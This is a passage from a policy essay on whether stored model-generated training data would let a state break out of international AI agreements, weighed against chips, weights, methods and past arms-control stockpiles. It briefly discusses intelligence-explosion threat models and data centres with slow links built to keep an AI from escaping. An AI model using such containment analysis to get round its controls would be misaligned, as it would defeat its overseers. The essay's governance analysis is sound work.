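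These findings are compatible with the estimate of 9% a year, because half of the innovations may not account for half of the gains. A method discovered on a small cluster may also bring its full benefit only in a large training run. But the findings show that a freeze would need limits on research as well as on computation, which is why the draft includes both. Even with both limits, methods could improve in several ways.

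Under the draft agreement, a party could train a new model with eight billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the banned level. This model would need about a twelfth as much computation per token as a teacher with 100 billion active parameters. Where its data was equally useful, the computation needed to replace the stored data would fall by the same factor. This is most likely for rewritten web text, which needs only a small teacher. For solutions to the hardest problems, the party would still depend on large models from before the agreement, although it could improve them a little with permitted fine-tuning.

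A party can get more out of an old model without changing its parameters by writing better instructions, choosing better problems or building better checkers. It can also run the same model more efficiently, as Hugging Face did with gpt-oss-120b. These gains may be large in the first year or two and then become harder to find. The draft's research restrictions would cover some advances in inference, but a new method would be hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering.

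If a developer in a country outside the agreement published a better model, every party could download it and use it to generate new training data. All stored solutions to hard problems might then lose much of their value within weeks. Barnett (2026) also warns in *The Closing Window* that researchers could move to countries that inspectors cannot easily monitor.

A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of a classified research programme. Barnett thinks it could be hard to recruit top researchers for such a programme unnoticed, because few people can currently advance the field. The programme would be easier to hide if AI systems could do the research. Secret progress would also make stockpiles harder to assess from outside. A party with better methods would know that its old data had become easy to replace, while its rivals might still count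 the data as a major advantage.

Scher and colleagues expect some progress "in spite of the bans". They want the agreement's technical body to track this progress by monitoring training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The same monitoring could also give a rough idea of how fast stored data was losing value, since it would show how much computation a small model needed to match an older one.

### Which data would a party refresh?

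A party would not need to replace the whole store at regular intervals. The table suggests when each kind of data would need attention if the freeze largely held.

| Stored data | Main cause of ageing | When to refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems and solutions | Better teachers, if any appear | Only when a clearly better teacher or checker is available |
| Programming tasks and rollouts | New versions of software | After major releases of the software concerned |
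| Rewritten web text | New events and changed facts | About once a year, by adding recent pages |
| Scores and preferences | Better judges and changes in what users want | When a new judge disagrees often with the old one |

Programming data needs the most frequent checks. PyTorch had 11 major releases between March 2021 and July 2024, or about one every four months. But the owner can find most of the outdated material automatically by running the stored solutions with the new version and checking which fail. The old model can then retry those tasks using the new documentation. Scored rollouts for reinforcement learning are an exception, because they go out of date when the model is updated.

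While inference remained legal, a party could refresh its data with little computing power, so ageing would be a weak safeguard against a party that can keep running its models. Using the 100-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier example to replace a tenth of its 10 trillion tokens each year would take 2.3 days on 10,000 H100s, or 0.6% of the fleet's time for the year. Producing the same amount by rewriting web pages with a small model would take about three hours.

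The same low cost gives the party little reason to start years ahead. It could generate most of its data in the last months before a planned withdrawal, when its facts would be current and its methods at their best. An early store is worth more to a party that expects to lose access to inference. Barnett notes that governments might power off their AI chips as a last resort if they could not trust the monitoring. Nobody could then legally update a store. Its programming data would slowly go out of date, but its mathematics data would still be usable when the chips came back on.

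## When would stored data matter more than chips, model weights or methods?

A party with enough chips can generate its data again if it has kept its old model's weights, the saved file of the model's parameters. With 10,000 H100s, it could regenerate the 10 trillion tokens of the earlier example in about 23 days, so the stockpile saves it only that much time. Other assets that build up during an agreement, especially chips, could save far more.

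### Growing computing power

The strongest case for worrying about chips comes from a dispute in July 2026. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China called Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Training would continue, but both governments would set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it at the same pace, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario. Data stockpiled under Plan A would therefore be for training above the ceiling.

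The deal is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. It holds back new software but lets the parties keep building data centres. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the new data centres would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous.

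The plan assumes that computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase therefore makes it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase, it would be 5⁴, or about 600, times faster than in 2030 and would take less than a day.

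Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepts the general point. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, he says that if superintelligence is a year away in 2029, it might be only a month away in 2033.

The 600-fold figure is hard to believe, because some steps have to wait for others no matter how many chips a party has. At the pace of current reinforcement learning, the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training would take 18 to 24 days, longer than the whole explosion that Forethought describes for 2033. AI researchers might well find faster methods, but finding them would take some time.

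The same growth in chips has the opposite effect on stored data. The time needed to regenerate a dataset is inversely proportional to computing power, so a hundredfold increase cuts 23 days to less than six hours, but the explosion as a whole becomes only 25 times faster. Data generation's share of breakout time would therefore fall to a quarter of what it was, unless the party also wanted much more data for larger models.

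### Accumulated methods

Forethought also points to software techniques that pile up unused. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their research, and an international body called the Consortium would decide which techniques were too dangerous to use. A party that broke the deal could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once.

Like a data stockpile, these techniques are something a party can lawfully prepare for a training run it is not yet allowed to carry out. They would probably matter more than stored data, because a better training method makes every chip more productive, while stored data removes one task from the schedule. But the techniques would be public, so they would give a defector no lead over a rival that abandoned the deal on the same day, whereas a private store of data could give it a lead, though perhaps a small one.

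In replies to readers of its announcement, the AI Futures Project says publication should reduce investment in new algorithms, since competitors could copy them. It considers this an advantage of the plan. It still expects some progress, because AI safety research tends to make systems more capable as a side effect.

Forethought leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which the parties stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" but prefers Plan A because governments can destroy chips and cannot uninvent algorithms.

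Stored data would be more valuable under Forethought's alternative than under Plan A, because replacing it would take longer. Suppose the number of chips stayed fixed and slow software progress reduced the compute needed to generate equally good data by a factor of 1.5 a year. After three years, a dataset that once took 23 days to generate would still take about seven. Under Plan A's growth in chips, it would take less than six hours. Forethought's alternative would also leave a smaller stock of dangerous hardware, though the seven days saved by storing the data would still be a small part of any likely breakout.

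### What would remain after the chips were destroyed?

Plan A addresses the hardware problem with a deterrent, mutually assured compute destruction. New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them. Kokotajlo expects staff to destroy their own chips before letting a rival capture them. The threat covers only data centres built after the deal, so carrying it out would return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before.

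Forethought doubts that the deterrent would work. A delay of a few days in detecting the violation or destroying the chips could be too long. The injured country might also decide not to act, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Fear of retaliation would then discourage the punishment rather than the first attack, as it does in nuclear deterrence. Kokotajlo concedes that if American companies believed they could build superintelligence safely, other governments might be unsure enough to let them proceed. He still thinks the world would be better off than without a deal, because everyone would have had several more years to study the danger.

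*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for offering few options between protest and destroying a large part of the economy. Kokotajlo answers that governments would use tariffs, export controls and other ordinary pressure in less serious disputes.

If the two countries carried out the threat, stored data would regain much of its importance. Forethought expects a defector to copy its weights and algorithms to safety before losing its data centres, and it could copy its data as well. It would then have to work with the chips that Plan A lets each country keep in "cold storage", in the same quantities as before the deal. With a hundredth of the computing power of 2033, it would again need 23 days to generate the dataset that had taken less than six hours.

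Stored data would matter most for China. Forethought puts the United States' share of the cold-storage chips at 80%, China's at 8% and everyone else's at 12%. With those shares, a dataset that the United States could regenerate in three days would take China a month.

### Destroyed or sealed weights

Chips can't replace stored data if the teacher model that generated it is gone. A party might lose its best models because an agreement requires it to delete them, as a proposal from September 2026 would.

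The proposal is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It would limit AI to a level from which a skilled, well-resourced team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, defined as fully automated AI improvement or the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons. Estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that a limit meant to leave three years might leave only one, which the proposal treats as the minimum governments need to react.

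The author thinks fully automated improvement may be only one to two years away at the present pace, so the limit would fall below today's best models. The author suggests destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Governments could adjust the limit later, for example by ordering the destruction of the strongest model still permitted if someone leaked a more efficient training method. They could also allow more chips in exchange for a lower limit on models, or the reverse, since a weaker model with twice as many chips might leave the same breakout time.

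If a model were destroyed, a party that had saved its output could fine-tune an older model on that output. DeepSeek's distilled models and the OpenThoughts experiments suggest that this would recover much of the lost model's ability on the kinds of task the saved output covered. If the store were small enough, the fine-tuning would not need approval under the MIRI draft.

A model trained on stored answers would copy the original least well on skills that rarely appear in those answers. Suppose a party had kept a million answers from ordinary use, and only one request in a million called for a certain skill. There would be a 37% chance that the skill appeared nowhere in the store. A skill that one request in 100,000 called for would appear about ten times, which may be too few for the new model to learn it. A deliberate stockpile could cover rare skills better than logs of ordinary use, but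 only the skills its owner had thought to test.

The party also could not ask the old model new questions, have it judge the new model's attempts or resume its training. On-policy distillation would be impossible because it needs the old model as a working teacher. In Thinking Machines' experiments, that method took several times less compute than further training on stored solutions. Saved probabilities would help a little, but they would cover only texts that the old model had already scored. The new model could generate more data itself, but that data would reflect its own weaknesses. Even if the new model matched the old one's benchmark scores, it might be much less capable in general use, as Epoch AI warns of distilled models.

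The damage from such a copy looks limited against a target of two to three years. Destroying weights can set parties back only as far as the best model that anyone can download, which the September proposal puts at six to eight months behind the leaders. If saved output closed half of that gap, it would undo three or four months of the setback at the ordinary pace of development. With fewer chips, the same progress would take longer, so the copy would save more time.

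A government willing to cheat would do better to keep the model weights rather than saved output. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte and fits on a single drive, while ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes. Saved output matters more to a party that actually deleted its weights or never had them. Few people have access to a leading company's weights, but millions of customers already hold pieces of its output.

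An agreement could also seal the weights in joint custody instead of destroying them. If a party got the weights back when the agreement lapsed, its stored data would save only the time needed to generate it again. If the party secretly broke the agreement, the weights would still be sealed, so the data would be nearly as valuable as if the weights had been destroyed.

Plan A might cause a similar loss by accident. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. The slow connections are meant to stop an AI from escaping, but they could also prevent an owner from saving its newest models before a rival destroyed the site. Any copies kept elsewhere would survive.

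It would be hard to serve customers under a limit this strict. If a terabyte takes 20 years to send, the connection can carry only about 1,600 bytes a second, or some 400 tokens. A single H100 generated tokens at more than three times that rate in SemiAnalysis' test of DeepSeek R1. A data centre that serves the public therefore has to let out far more text than the limit allows. Kokotajlo says such centres would stay private under Plan A, while research centres would publish their work. A party could build a stockpile from the text sent to customers even if it could never extract the weights.

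### A foreign model that is no longer available

A country that trains its models on the outputs of foreign models can also lose access to them. Kokotajlo describes Chinese AI progress as heavily dependent on American progress, partly through distillation, and expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) cites reports of covert distillation by Chinese developers and concludes that if they need it to match American models, American companies are in much less danger of losing their lead.

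If access ended, Chinese developers could not collect more output from the American models, however many chips they had. The answers they had already collected would be irreplaceable until one of them had a model of the same quality. But those answers would contain less information than a state could record from its own models, because commercial services generally do not give customers the model's full reasoning or its probabilities for every token.

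The agreement's terms would determine how long the stored answers kept their value. A strict ban on training could preserve the American lead, and with it the value of the answers, for years. Plan A instead lets other countries catch up, and with public research and more chips, China could soon have equally good teacher models of its own.

### Small hidden clusters

Stored data can also matter when a party has its old weights but very few chips. With 1,000 hidden H100s, generating the example dataset would take 234 days. But the AI Futures Project imagines a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, built with smuggled chips under a Chinese hydroelectric power station. That cluster could generate the same dataset in 11 hours.

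Even a cluster of that size would be tiny beside the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that exist worldwide at the start of 2029 in the scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could build superintelligence in two years should expect the open projects, with far more computing power, to do it in months.

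This argument concerns chips. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had considered including data trends in its model and decided against it, but might reconsider. Leaving them out probably does not change the result much. Even if the hidden project used half its chip time to generate data, a complete stockpile would cut ten years to five. The true share should be much lower, because the project also needs chips for experiments, which stored data cannot replace.

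Stored data becomes essential to the owner of a very small cluster only when the owner can no longer generate data on declared chips, either because the chips are gone or because inspectors have begun to watch their output closely.

### Comparing the assets

How useful each of the four assets is depends on which others a party has. A party with chips and model weights can generate new data. If it has lost the weights, it can use chips and stored data only to train a new model to imitate the lost one. Without chips, the other three assets are of little use for training. Stored data might save a few weeks of data generation, but that would hardly matter to a party that had to wait for governments to rebuild a dismantled chip industry.

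Unlike the other assets, chips also wear out. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that most would fail after about five years of use, which would hurt a covert project that could not replace them. The table's estimates for data and methods assume the conditions described in earlier sections.

| Asset | Time it saves | Ease of copying | Visibility | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
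| Data | 11 hours with 500,000 chips, 23 days with 10,000, 234 days with 1,000; more if the teacher is gone | Easy: about 40 gigabytes for a million long solutions, 40 terabytes for 10 trillion tokens | Very low; it looks like ordinary logs | Slow for mathematics, faster for software and news; loses about two-thirds of its replacement value a year if AI progress continues |
| Weights | The weeks or months of the original training, plus the time to generate data while enough chips are available | Easy for anyone with access: about a terabyte for a trillion parameters | Low in storage; running a large model takes visible hardware | Knowledge becomes dated, and newer models overtake it if training continues |
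| Chips | About four months for the fastest new data centre, a decade or more if the industry is gone | Very hard; only a few factories can make them | High for large clusters, low for small ones | Perhaps five years of heavy use |
| Methods | No clear limit; a year of progress at recent rates cuts the computation for a given model to about a third or less | Easiest; a researcher can carry them in memory | Low until someone uses them; none are secret if the agreement requires publication | Do not wear out, but better methods replace them |

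## What do rules on nuclear, chemical and missile stockpiles show?

Arms-control negotiators have often had to deal with material that a state may lawfully hold but could use in a weapon if it left an agreement. They capped Iran's stock of such material. When a state leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), many governments want inspections of its existing material to continue. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban stockpiles depending on their purpose, and the American and Russian agreements on long-range missiles did not limit stored warheads.

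### Iran's enriched uranium

In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Their *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) allowed Iran to enrich uranium to at most 3.67% for 15 years. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. It had to sell any excess abroad in exchange for natural uranium or dilute it to the natural level. Iran gave up 98% of its stockpile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

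Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to around 90% in most weapons. Most of the work comes early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. A plant that keeps all seven must remove 860 other atoms to reach 5%, another 105 to reach 20%, about 23 more to reach 60%, and four more to reach 90%.

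Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units, a better measure than counting atoms. Goldston (2026) calculated in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* that Iran had put about 55,330 units into the 60% uranium it held in June 2025. Enriching all of it to 90% would take only 564 more, so Iran had already done 99% of the work needed to reach 90%.

The deal also limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years. The table shows roughly how long those centrifuges would have needed to make enough material for one bomb, depending on what Iran had stockpiled. It uses figures for separative work and centrifuge output from Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. One bomb here means 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a "significant quantity".

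| Enriched uranium in store | Time to produce material for one bomb |
|---|---|
| None | 16 months |
| 300 kilograms of gas at 3.67%, the deal's limit | 13 months |
| Enough for one bomb, at 5% | 5 months |
| Enough for one bomb, at 60% | 2 weeks |

The second row is close to the 12 months that American officials estimated. The cap on centrifuges would not have kept Iran a year away without the cap on stored uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a former White House official who wrote that the one-year goal was meant to give other countries time to respond.

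President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the stockpile limit for another year, then announced that it would stop. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had exceeded 300 kilograms (Arms Control Association, *Restoring the JCPOA’s Nuclear Limits*). The next table shows Iran's stock and estimated breakout time. The figures up to 2020 come from the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). The 2025 stock figure comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), and the 2025 breakout time is an estimate by the US Defense Intelligence Agency.

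| Date | Enriched uranium | Time to material for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, before an interim deal | About 200 kg at 20%, plus a larger stock at 3.67% | 2–3 months |
| While Iran observed the 2015 deal | Up to 300 kg at 3.67% | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | 1,088 kg at 2–4.5% | 3–6 months |
| Mid-2025 | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at up to 60% | Probably less than a week |

The time Iran needed to build a usable weapon fell much less than these figures suggest. A bomb also needs a design, explosives, a detonation system and a metal core. According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence estimated in 2015 that this work would take about a year and that Iran could do it while enriching uranium. In 2022, when enrichment for one bomb would have taken as little as a week, a State Department official still estimated that the other work would take about a year. In 2023,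 a US general estimated several months, without explaining why. A data stockpile would likewise remove only one stage of a breakout.

Experience also shortened Iran's breakout time, and returning to the limits could not undo that. State Department officials estimated that even if Iran had resumed full compliance, it would have been less than a year from having enough material for a bomb, because it had learned to run better centrifuges.

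All these estimates assume that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government long thought it was more likely to use secret ones. A stockpile of enriched uranium would save even more time at a secret plant. Iran Watch calculated that a hidden plant with 3,132 centrifuges, including newer types, would need 496 days to produce material for five bombs from natural uranium, but only 15 days from 60% enriched uranium. With a third as many centrifuges, it would need 1,535 days from natural uranium and 45 from 60% enriched uranium. The stockpile saves more days at a smaller plant, just as stored data saves more days on a small hidden cluster than on a large one.

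### The dispute over the uranium in late 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The two countries began attacking again in February 2026. In June 2026, the IAEA reported that it could no longer give the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stock. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not whether anyone was moving the uranium.

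A memorandum between the United States and Iran, also from June 2026, called for Iran to at least dilute the uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that by mid-November, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

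Talks between the US and Iran then stalled over the stockpile. The US demanded written guarantees that Iran would eliminate it and not resume enrichment, according to one senior source cited in an Al Arabiya report and relayed by webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran's foreign minister was willing to negotiate over the uranium enriched to 60% but not to send it abroad. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that refusal.

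### Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the NPT allows a state to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain its reasons.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, it gave notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice that June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In a 1994 agreement with the United States, it promised to freeze its reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors monitored the storage of about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

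In December 2002, North Korea broke the inspectors' seals and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but the last day of its notice period in 1993. By its own account, it finished extracting the plutonium from the rods within months. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Inspection had kept the rods out of use for eight years, but they were still just as useful to North Korea when the inspectors left.

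The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no rule on what happens to nuclear material that a state acquired as a member. The standard inspection agreement, known as a safeguards agreement, stays in force only while the state belongs to the treaty. A lawful withdrawal therefore ends inspections under that agreement, even of material the state obtained because other countries trusted its membership.

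In September 2009, the Security Council addressed this gap in Resolution 1887. It urged exporters to require that safeguards continue on anything they had supplied if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement, and encouraged them to reserve the right to demand the goods back. Both provisions also cover nuclear material that the buyer produces with the supplied equipment. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, proposed requiring states found in breach of their obligations to accept a safeguards agreement that would remain in force after withdrawal.

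These proposals would have done little about the fuel rods at Yongbyon, because North Korea had built the reactor itself and no supplier could ask for the rods back. A party that generates data with its own models also has no supplier, although such a rule might cover data from a foreign company's model.

Continued safeguards also depend on inspectors having access. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and Iran has never left the NPT. Yet Britain, France, Germany and the United States noted in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency had not seen the highly enriched uranium for over a year. A continuing obligation does at least make it unlawful to refuse access, which gives other governments firmer grounds for sanctions. Resolution 1887 also affirmed that a state remains responsible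 for violations it committed before withdrawing. That principle would not help against a party that had stockpiled data lawfully, because the party would have committed no earlier violation.

### Bans that depend on purpose

Under the chemical and biological weapons treaties, whether a stockpile is legal depends on its purpose, and its type and quantity serve as evidence of that purpose. Negotiators could not ban every substance that might be used as a weapon, because some have peaceful uses. For example, chlorine purifies drinking water, and vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes.

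Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as medicine. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that suit that purpose. A new poison made as a weapon is therefore illegal even if it isn't on any list.

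The two treaties differ greatly in how they check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). States must declare their weapons, destroy them under inspection, and open many industrial plants to inspectors. Each state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals the treaty lists as most dangerous, and only for research, medicine and protection. By July 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

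The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant may hold valuable commercial secrets. An inspector would have to look closely at a lawful business to judge what it was for. Negotiations on a verification protocol failed in 2001, partly over those secrets and partly over biodefence and export controls.

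Both treaties have failed to prevent hidden programmes. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work after signing the ban, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. A scientist who defected in 1989 told Western governments how large Biopreparat was. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

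Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW experts found gaps in the declaration but could not establish everything that was missing. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin in an April 2017 attack. In 2011, Libya's new government declared chemical weapons that Muammar Gaddafi's government had hidden.

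The chemical treaty also lets a member demand an inspection of any suspect site in another member state, but no government has ever done so. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari say these challenge inspections go unused because powerful allies protect violators. They suggest that an AI inspectorate should act automatically on unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make the accusation. Automatic inspections of this kind could not detect a data stockpile, because generating one looks like ordinary use of a model.

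A ban based on a stockpile's purpose would in principle suit model-generated data, but the record of these treaties suggests it would matter mainly after a leak, a defection or an open violation had revealed that purpose.

### Warheads left in storage

The START treaties limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage.

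The resulting reserves were large. The Minuteman III missile can carry up to three warheads, but the United States reduced each missile to one and kept many of the warheads it removed. In early 2025, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the country had about 1,930 warheads in reserve and 1,770 deployed. Russia also had a reserve, but its officials complained for years about how many warheads the United States could put back on its missiles.

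The two sides accepted this because a stored warhead needs a missile or bomber to reach its target. Launchers take years to build, and satellites can count many of them. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried. Reloading a large force would take many months, and the other side would have a good chance of noticing the work at silos and submarine bases.

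Missiles are much easier to count than warheads because they are too big to carry out of a factory unnoticed. Under an earlier treaty on shorter-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The researchers' database of 33 arms-control treaties contains ten clauses that protect satellites and other national monitoring systems from interference, and seven that ban concealment. All 17 clauses are in treaties between two parties.

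In 1997, US President Bill Clinton and Russian President Boris Yeltsin agreed that a third START treaty should go further and include the destruction of warheads and more openness about stocks, but their governments never concluded it. Inspectors would have had to identify real warheads without learning secret details of their design.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty's limits on launchers contained the danger from stored warheads only while it was in force. Since it expired, loading those warheads onto missiles has been the fastest way for the United States or Russia to enlarge its deployed missile force.

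### How well do the precedents fit data?

The table compares the four kinds of stockpile with model-generated data on the points that matter most for a rule.

| Stockpile | Can the owner copy it? | What can inspectors detect? | Does ordinary business produce it? | Is there an agreed quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | No | Radiation, weight and traces of particles | Yes, but only a few plants, mostly at low enrichment | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
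| Chemical agents | No, the owner must make more | Chemical traces | Some of them, in huge amounts | One tonne per state for the most dangerous |
| Biological agents | Yes, living ones can multiply | Biological traces, with close access | Often | None |
| Stored warheads | No | Radiation at close range | No | None for storage |
| Model-generated data | Yes, exactly and almost free | Nothing distinctive | Yes, constantly | None |

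The Iran deal's main remedy was to reduce the stockpile, which would work poorly for training data because data can be copied. When Iran shipped uranium abroad or diluted it, it had less, and inspectors could weigh what was left. A party that deletes a file in front of inspectors may still have a perfect copy elsewhere. Biological agents are the closest precedent, since the owner of a single vial can grow a new stock. The duty to destroy biological weapons therefore gives little assurance unless a state also gives up the programme behind them.

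Uranium's physical signature helps only inspectors who can get near it, as the lost stock in Iran shows. But if Iran let them in, they could measure the uranium they found and compare it with their last estimate, which was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. Inspectors with full access to a data centre could measure the size of its files, but they could not tell whether they had seen every copy or what the owner planned to do with the data.

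Companies produce model-generated training data commercially, which makes it more like biological agents than uranium. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Daley places such clusters between missile silos and fermenters because they are large and visible like silos but have many uses like fermenters. A data stockpile also has many uses, but it is not visible like a silo.

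The agreed quantity for uranium is partly a convention. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% would be enough for nine bombs by Goldston's calculation. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* derives a figure of 41.7 kilograms per bomb from the IAEA's definition, which would make it enough for ten. Iran Watch uses 33.4 kilograms, which would make it enough for 13. Governments can tolerate this disagreement because weight and enrichment together are a good measure of the work still to do. The number of tokens in a data stockpile gives no such measure. A small model could easily replace ten trillion tokens of rewritten web text, but ten billion tokens of solutions from a deleted model might be irreplaceable.

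Stored data is less worrying than enriched uranium, mainly because it speeds up a breakout much less. In Iran Watch's example, starting from uranium enriched to 60% instead of natural uranium cuts enrichment time by 97%. A full data stockpile would shorten the whole breakout by about 10% for a party with 10,000 H100s and its old models. A cap on stored data would therefore usually delay a breakout much less than the cap on uranium, even if it were as easy to verify.

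START is therefore the more useful model where an agreement also limits chips. Stored data can't be used without chips, just as stored warheads can't be delivered without missiles, and large clusters, like missile silos, are hard to hide. The comparison is weakest for a small covert cluster, which might train for months without being detected. The two kinds of stockpile also differ when an agreement lapses, because the United States and Russia would need years to replace their stored warheads, while a major power with its chips and models intact could replace most of its stored data in days.

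## Could any treaty obligation deal with a data stockpile?

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has no article on stored data. Several of its articles would still affect a stockpile, because they control the training runs that would use it or the chips those runs need.

### What the MIRI draft already covers

Article IV comes closest to covering a data stockpile. A party that plans a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first show the agreement's technical body all the training code and data. The body's staff read the data under supervision and may not take storage devices away. If they do not get enough access, the body can refuse the run. The staff would therefore see any stockpiled data used in a run of this size, but not data kept for later.

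Article II's definition of frontier methods includes data generation, and training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could therefore bar these runs from training on the output of models that predate the agreement by leaving that technique off the list. But the definition excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, so a party needs no approval to run an old model and keep its answers.

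Article VI addresses stockpiling, but only of chips. It lets the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, limit the yearly production of AI chips so that no party can build a reserve that would speed its path to superintelligence after withdrawal. The same reasoning applies to data, but much less strongly.

Article XV, which sets the 12-month notice period, requires a departing state to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous systems. The state must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its "ASI-enabling assets". The only example the article gives of these assets is equipment for making advanced chips.

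Whether that phrase includes stored data depends on how it is interpreted. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) gives a term its ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The article is meant to leave the state unable to train, which is a reason to include data. But the context suggests that the phrase means hardware. The state must move the assets out of its territory or make them inoperable, as Article V describes for chips, and neither instruction makes much sense for a file that anyone can copy. If all useful text counted, the state would also have to surrender its collections of human writing. So a government that wanted to keep its data would probably have the better argument.

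The general ban in Article I is no clearer, because it covers activities only "as described in this Agreement" and no later article describes stored text. The United States and China could easily amend the agreement to cover it, because amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on them, but finding a rule that inspectors could enforce would be much harder.

### What checks on inference can prove

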